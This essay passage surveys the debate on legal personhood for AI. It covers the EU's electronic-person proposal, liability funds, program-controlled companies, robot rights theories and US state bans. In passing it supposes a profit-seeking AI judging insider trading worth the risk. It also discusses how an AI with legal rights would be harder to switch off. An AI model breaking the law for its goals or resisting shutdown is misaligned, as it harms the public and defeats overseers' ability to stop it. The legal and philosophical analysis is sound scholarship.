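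The main example Bryson, Diamantis and Grant give is the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. It borrowed heavily, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay. The creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the council and the House of Lords found no rule that made its members liable for its debts. Courts occasionally "pierce the veil" of a company and make the people behind it pay, but they have no precedents to follow for a new kind of legal person. Bryson and her co-authors expected people to use electronic persons in the same way, as liability shields for activities with a high legal risk.

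They feared a second kind of abuse, in which no human is behind the legal person. A robot might run for years without human direction and have no money when somebody sued it. A court can still demand an apology from a bankrupt human, or in some cases jail them, but neither would mean much for a robot.

Accident victims are, if anything, in more danger than the Tin Council's creditors, because they cannot ask for guarantees beforehand as the creditors could have done. Pagallo answers that only practical tests can show whether the law can keep robots accountable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that very careful planning might work. The two sides disagree about who has to show that it would, and paragraph 59(f) contained no plan. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, argues that defenders who point to companies ignore the problems corporate personality has caused, and that lawmakers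 who copy it would copy those problems too.

### What a capped fund does to a victim

Gerhard Wagner, a scholar of private law and the economics of law at Humboldt University in Berlin, warns in *Robot Liability* (2018) that electronic persons would shift the cost of accidents from the manufacturers who design the algorithms to users. Liability encourages care when it falls on somebody who can prevent accidents and wants to avoid paying for them, so making a robot liable helps only if it costs a human or a company something. A robot also starts with no assets, so its victims bear the loss unless the law forces somebody to provide money or insurance.

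An invented example shows how much depends on the details. A company runs a delivery robot with a €50,000 fund. The robot starts a fire in a family's garage that does €80,000 of property damage.

| Arrangement | The family recovers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company is strictly liable as owner | €80,000 | If the company is bankrupt, the family may get very little |
| The robot is an electronic person and only its fund is liable | €50,000 | An earlier accident may already have used up part of the fund |
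| The company must carry insurance for at least €80,000 | €80,000, even if the company is bankrupt | If the legal minimum is too low, the family has to claim the rest from the company |

The cap also weakens the company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose such a fire has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a better sensor costing €600 a year would prevent it. Under full liability, the company expects to lose €800 a year (1% of €80,000) without the sensor, so the sensor is worth buying. Under the capped fund, it expects to lose only €500, so it saves money by leaving the sensor out. An insurer that must pay the full €80,000 has a reason to charge less for a robot with the sensor, which restores the incentive as long as the insurer can tell which robots have one.

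The example involves property damage because, under paragraph 52 of the European Parliament's resolution, the future law should not limit damages for other kinds of harm solely on the ground that a machine caused it. If the robot had broken somebody's leg, the victim could claim the full amount. This partly answers the shield objection, but a victim entitled to €80,000 could still collect only €50,000 from a robot that had €50,000, and somebody else would have to pay the rest.

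Wagner does see a use for the electronic person if robots become "unbundled", with customers buying the hardware from one firm and the software from another. A victim might then not know whom to blame. If the victim could sue an insured robot, the insurer would pay and then bear the risk of trying to recover the money from the manufacturer, the programmer or the user. Until unbundling happens on a large scale, Wagner would concentrate on product liability.

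### The shield that companies already have

Defenders can reply that lawmakers could set a minimum fund, as many do for companies, and that €80,000 would have paid the family in full. But a fund large enough for the worst accident would go unused for most robots most of the time, whereas insurance spreads the cost over all of them. A sensible legislature would therefore choose insurance, which could just as well cover the company that owns the robot.

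They can also point out that companies can already limit their liability. The delivery company could set up a subsidiary with €50,000, let it own the robot, and leave the family with the same shortfall. This is a fair answer to the claim that electronic persons would introduce limited liability for accidents. But a subsidiary has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish, and an electronic person might have none.

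A company might not need active humans either. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing company law could already let an autonomous system control a company. A founder sets up a limited liability company, an American form whose internal rules are largely up to its founders. The founder writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. The program is still not a legal person, but it controls one that can own property, make contracts and sue. Whether the company can survive the founder's withdrawal is open to dispute, because American statutes commonly dissolve a company that goes too long without a member.

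Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, was alarmed by the technique. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he warned that companies under a program's control would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. A ban in one state or country would achieve little, because companies can move their registration and jurisdictions compete for the business. LoPucki's argument weakens the case for electronic persons as a convenience, but it also means that refusing to create them does not keep programs out of company law. Parliament's public register would at least have been more open than company registration, since it would have named the contributors to each robot's fund.

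In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, revived this route by proposing "non-human corporations". LoPucki's warning applies to any such company that can operate without a human who controls it and is accountable for it.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), another revival of the idea, is closer to the European debate. It proposes a narrow legal person for systems that meet set criteria, such as pursuing goals on their own and planning over long periods. Cyprus or Malta would test it, with a fixed purpose for each system, regular audits and conditions for ending the experiment. This is much more specific than anything Parliament offered. But the proposal rests on the claim that opponents in 2017 had only practical objections, when Nevejans and the signatories of the open letter plainly had philosophical ones too. Audits might also stop a badly run system early, but they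 would not by themselves compensate the family for its garage.

### What the EU did instead

The Commission announced its approach to AI on 25 April 2018, two weeks after news of the open letter broke. Pagallo notes that the announcement did not mention electronic persons. In it, the Commission promised guidance on applying the existing product liability directive to new technology.

In November 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission advised against electronic personhood in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. The group found that existing natural or legal persons can generally be held responsible for the harm that even fully autonomous systems cause. It argued that an electronic person would need a fund to pay claims, which would in effect cap liability, and that victims would then try to get around the cap by bringing claims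 against the people behind the system. The group preferred strict liability for those who operate risky technology in public places, with compulsory insurance where the danger justified it.

Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and insured for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The family in the example would have recovered everything if the delivery robot had counted as high-risk. However, the cap on compensation for injuries is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution.

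The Commission did not adopt that scheme. In September 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that kept the requirement of fault but would have helped victims prove their case. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

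The EU did adopt the new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The family could claim the full €80,000 from the robot's manufacturer without proving fault, but they would have to prove a defect. If the technology made this excessively difficult, the court would presume a defect once they showed that one was likely. If the robot was not defective, their claim would depend on national law, which may or may not make the delivery company pay without proof of fault.

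## Whether personhood should depend on what a machine is

Insurance and product liability law protect people harmed by machines, so they can't settle Solum's second case, in which an AI asks a court for its freedom. Philosophers discuss that kind of claim as a question of moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. Many assume that a machine's moral status depends on its properties, such as whether it is conscious or can suffer. David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, thinks the debate shouldn't start with those properties.

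### Can robots have rights, and should they?

In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel separates whether robots can have rights from whether they should. Answering yes or no to each question gives four positions, which also serve as the titles of the book's chapters (Ginszt, *The Status of Robots in Moral and Legal Systems*, 2019).

People who think robots neither can nor should have rights regard them as tools, like hammers. People who think robots can and should have rights are usually talking about future machines, and argue that a robot with the same morally important capacities as a human would deserve the same rights. Joanna Bryson accepts that people could create robots with rights but thinks they shouldn't, which is the view behind her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves". Kate Darling comes closest to the remaining position, that robots should have some legal protection even if they cannot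 have rights. She argues that people grow attached to lifelike robots, and that someone who gets used to kicking a robot dog may find it easier to kick a real one.

Gunkel mainly objects that this debate makes everything depend on first finding out what a robot is. Philosophers disagree about which property matters and about what consciousness means. Even if they agreed, nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, which is why the lawyers in Solum's imagined trial could argue about zombies. Gunkel proposes to start from relationships instead. He thinks moral status generally arises from how we meet and respond to others. A family, for example, treats its dog as one of the household without first testing it for consciousness. Teubner had said something similar about actants in a market, but Gunkel applies the idea to morality.

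Relationships can be unjust, which is a difficulty for this view. Slave owners lived alongside their slaves and treated them as property, and the plainest explanation of why this was wrong refers to something about the slaves, such as their capacity to suffer. Gunkel can reply that people have also used tests of inner properties, such as rationality, to exclude other humans. That is a good reason to distrust such tests, but it doesn't show that relationships are a better guide.

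Gunkel distinguishes whether robots can have rights from whether they should. He treats the first as a question of fact, so arguing that robots should have rights because they can have them would mean deriving a moral conclusion from a fact alone. The Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki objects in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) that deciding what makes something capable of holding rights is already a moral question. This seems right, though Gunkel's four positions remain a useful way to sort the literature.

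Gunkel's later book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) examines the division between persons and things, which both sides of the debate take for granted. Robots are manufactured objects, but they also talk to us and have a social presence. Gunkel places them in neither category and argues for a new moral and legal classification. In an essay for the MIT Press Reader, *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, he also warns that people argue about rights without saying what they mean by them. He recommends the scheme of the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who had sorted rights into four kinds a century earlier. Under that scheme, an AI system could have a power, such as the ability to bind its user to a contract, without having a claim on other people, such as protection against being smashed.

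### Who would gain from robot rights

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that the idea of robot rights is harmful. They think machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They start from the lived experience of actual people, many of whom are under constant digital surveillance. Since machines already harm marginalized people most, they want AI ethics to focus on limiting machines. On the legal side, they compare robot rights to corporate rights, which in their view have mainly helped the owners of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" that could protect the firms behind today's AI from legal accountability.

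This goes further than Bryson, who also wants robots to remain property. In an earlier paper, *Robot Rights?* (2020), Birhane and van Dijk object that to call a robot a slave is already to imagine it as human. The comparison with companies has since appeared in the general press, in Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026).

A lawsuit in Florida shows why legal personhood for AI raises concerns about accountability. Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after the death of her teenage son, who had used its chatbots. She blamed the company in her complaint, while Alexander, Simon and Pinard read the company's motion to dismiss as implying that the user was responsible. Because the chatbot is legally an object, the court could not consider whether it was also to blame. If it were a legal person with duties of its own, the company could have blamed it as well.

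The claim about distraction is harder to assess because it assumes that attention to robot rights reduces attention to people. That is possible, but someone would have to measure it. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes the point more cautiously. It argues that theories of robot rights, including some based on relationships, can lower the priority given to present harms, but it does not ask philosophers to stop studying the moral status of machines.

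Gunkel's approach suggests a partial answer. Birhane and van Dijk themselves report that some in the debate hope that questioning who counts as a person will expose old exclusions in Western ethics and help oppressed groups. If it did, the debate would benefit people as well as machines, but it would not help a claimant like Garcia.

Robot rights could help or harm the firms that own the robots, depending on the right. A robot that could be sued in its owner's place would be useful to the owner. A robot with the right to free speech, which American companies already have, might be useful too. But a firm whose robots could refuse to be sold would lose its product. Arguments for or against "robot rights" as a whole therefore overlook important differences between the rights.

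### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki's theory of legal personhood is designed for this problem. He rejects the usual definition of a legal person as anything with rights or duties, which is roughly the definition Solum took from Gray. Suppose a legislature comes to believe household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against certain kinds of cruelty. If the robots matter for their own sake, Kurki says, they now have rights. But animals have similar rights and slaves once did, and lawyers class neither as legal persons. He thinks the robots would probably become legal persons if nobody could own them any longer and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

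In Kurki's Bundle Theory, legal personhood is a cluster of separable elements, including protection of one's life, the ability to own property and make contracts, legal responsibility, and freedom from being owned. An AI of "ultimate value", one that matters for its own sake, could be a passive legal person like an infant, who has rights but cannot exercise legal powers. An AI without ultimate value could be a legal person only by actively answering for legal duties or managing what Kurki calls a legal platform, a named set of assets, contracts and debts.

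His example is a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript and has an AI do all its work. The AI doesn't care about the manuscript, but the bored human board members it replaced may not have cared either. As administrator, the AI could still hold the foundation's claims against others, because the founders thought the manuscript worth preserving. If the foundation replaced the AI with a newer model after five years, the old one would lose those claims.

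For any such arrangement, Kurki also asks how separate the AI's platform is from its owner's and how far the AI can act without supervision. A bank that lets an AI run a subsidiary has separated the subsidiary's debts from its own, but it can close the subsidiary at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman peculium and does not count the AI as a legal person. If a company's founder could withdraw permanently and leave a program in charge, as Shawn Bayern suggested, the program would count as a legal person. It would remain one even if it malfunctioned and began to harm everybody, although Kurki thinks a legal system that allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake.

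In paragraph 59(f), Parliament said that an electronic person would pay for the damage it caused, but not whether the owner could cancel the arrangement, sell the robot or overrule its decisions. This omission matters under the theory because, if the owner could do all three, the electronic person would be little more than a peculium, the property that a Roman master let a slave manage but still legally owned.

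Kurki also answers the question of punishment, which Solum left unresolved. An AI that pursues profit might calculate that insider trading is worth the risk. A fine would change that calculation. So would the threat of being disabled, even if the AI has no fear of death, because a disabled AI cannot achieve its goals.

### Object, company or person

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, is more sceptical about punishment. He notes that a fine would deter an AI only if it were programmed to seek profit without regard for the criminal law, and that the state can recall a dangerous product without first making it a person. He also distinguishes instrumental reasons for personhood, such as having somebody to sue, from inherent ones, which appeal to what the entity deserves. He thinks advocates of AI personhood often start with instrumental reasons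 and quietly rely on inherent ones. They compare an AI to a company, and then suggest that an AI indistinguishable from a human should have a human's status.

Neither kind persuades him. He thinks the gaps in accountability are overstated, and says that if a central fund paid an AI's damages, the AI's personhood would be "a mere formality". He also corrects Pagallo's example of Vital, the program on a company board. Vital was never legally a director, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that it had only observer status.

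Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, extends the argument to AI that surpasses humans in every domain. He says most legal systems could grant AI systems personhood, but none has to, and none should for now. He sets out four possible policies: reserving personhood for humans and their institutions, banning self-aware or self-replicating machines, letting AI systems act for people without being legal persons, and coordinating the rules internationally. He recommends "guardianship today, openness tomorrow", under which AI systems would remain property, but the law could reconsider their status if one showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

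Chesterman writes that machines do not suffer and only simulate a response, but also that we do not yet understand consciousness even in ourselves. If we do not, it is hard to see how he can be sure about machines, or how a court would recognise the evidence his condition requires.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2026), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, try to avoid the problem by asking which of three statuses would keep the law coherent. The law could go on treating AI systems as objects. It could create fictional persons, like companies, to deal with matters concerning them. Or it could recognise some of them as non-fictional persons, a category that now contains only humans. The state creates fictional persons and can dissolve them, but it only recognises non-fictional persons, whose basic rights it did not give and cannot simply take away.

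A hypothetical case shows the difference. A widower leaves his savings to the companion robot he has lived with for ten years, and his children want to sell the robot.

| Status of the robot | Who could receive the savings? | Could the children sell the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The children, or whoever else inherits | Yes |
| Object with a fictional person attached | A company set up for the robot, with humans in charge | Yes, unless the company owns the robot |
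| Non-fictional person | The robot | No |

Alexander and colleagues think the law should treat AI systems as of 2025, including chatbots, as objects. Object status strains accident and copyright law, but less than personhood would. They expect the balance to change if robots become very humanlike and people want to marry them, leave them money or free them. Fictional personhood, the kind companies have, would then be a poor fit, they argue. Someone who incorporates an art supply shop does not become the shop, and a company set up for a robot would likewise be separate from the robot, which would still be an object. The company's rights would also be of the wrong kind and could be withdrawn. They therefore tentatively recommend non-fictional personhood for a small class of future systems, and ask for expert panels to set the criteria.

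They reject mixtures of these statuses, and on this point they disagree with Gunkel. A monarch can make somebody a knight, but nobody can confer personhood by decree, because someone must already be a person to take on a role like knighthood. If relationships make a robot a person, either the law is discovering a fact and the robot is a non-fictional person, or people are deciding to treat it as a person and the law is creating a fiction. Gunkel could accept the first alternative, since he describes the relationships as observable. But he would then need to say which relationships are enough, and he would face much the same problem as those who look for consciousness.

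The appeal to coherence has a weakness too. Alexander and colleagues say that they do not assume future AI systems will be sentient. Yet their main objection to keeping humanlike robots as objects is that it would create something close to a class of slaves. Slavery law was incoherent because it treated people as property. If a robot has no inner life, owning it may look like slavery without being slavery, and the law could stay coherent by not allowing people to marry it. So the argument seems to require deciding whether these robots are sentient, a question Alexander and colleagues set aside.

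Another worry is safety, because an AI with a right to life would be harder to switch off. Alexander and colleagues reply that courts already weigh one person's rights against another's, and that pausing an AI need not harm it permanently. They add that an AI might cooperate more readily with a recall if it expected the law to respect its interests. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) observes that the problem does not arise for AI systems with corporate personhood, because the state can dissolve a company. Dissolving the company would remove the legal person, but somebody would still have to stop the program.

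### What the public thinks

The 2017 resolution also prompted researchers to survey public opinion. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online users for their first impressions of 11 rights that future AI systems and robots might have. Participants opposed most of them but supported a right against cruel treatment. They became more favourable after reading about other non-humans with rights, or after reading corrections of common misconceptions about the proposal. A repeat with 164 people, chosen to better represent the US population, gave similar results, though both surveys took place before chatbots became part of daily life.

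*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a newer survey of 838 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The median member of the public gave a 30% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median researcher gave 25%. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

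These surveys help to predict what a legislature could pass, and the earlier one shows how much people's answers depend on how the proposal is explained. Public opinion is a legitimate consideration for fictional persons, which exist to serve the public's purposes, but it cannot show whether a machine is conscious. It also doesn't settle the matter on Gunkel's view, which looks to relationships with real robots rather than opinions about imaginary ones.

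### The states that have ruled it out

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI while philosophers still debate it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's House Bill 249 of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI, bodies of water, land, plants and animals. All three laws have taken effect. Their wording suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

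The main argument for such laws, which Chesterman gives, is that they stop courts from drifting into recognising AI systems case by case. They also keep responsibility with humans, as Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale want. But Chesterman's advice to leave open the possibility of personhood counts against a permanent ban, although a legislature can always repeal a statute. Alexander and colleagues worry about states adopting different rules. If one state freed a robot and its owner took it to Utah, the courts there would have to treat it as property again.

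Kurki's theory raises a different problem, because a ban on "personhood" leaves unclear which elements of the bundle it forbids. On his account, Utah could still pass a Robot Welfare Act, since protecting robots from cruelty would not make them persons, but on the usual definition it might not be able to. Utah's ban also doesn't mention companies controlled by a program. If Bayern's technique worked there, the state could say it had recognised only a company, while Kurki would say the program had become a legal person.
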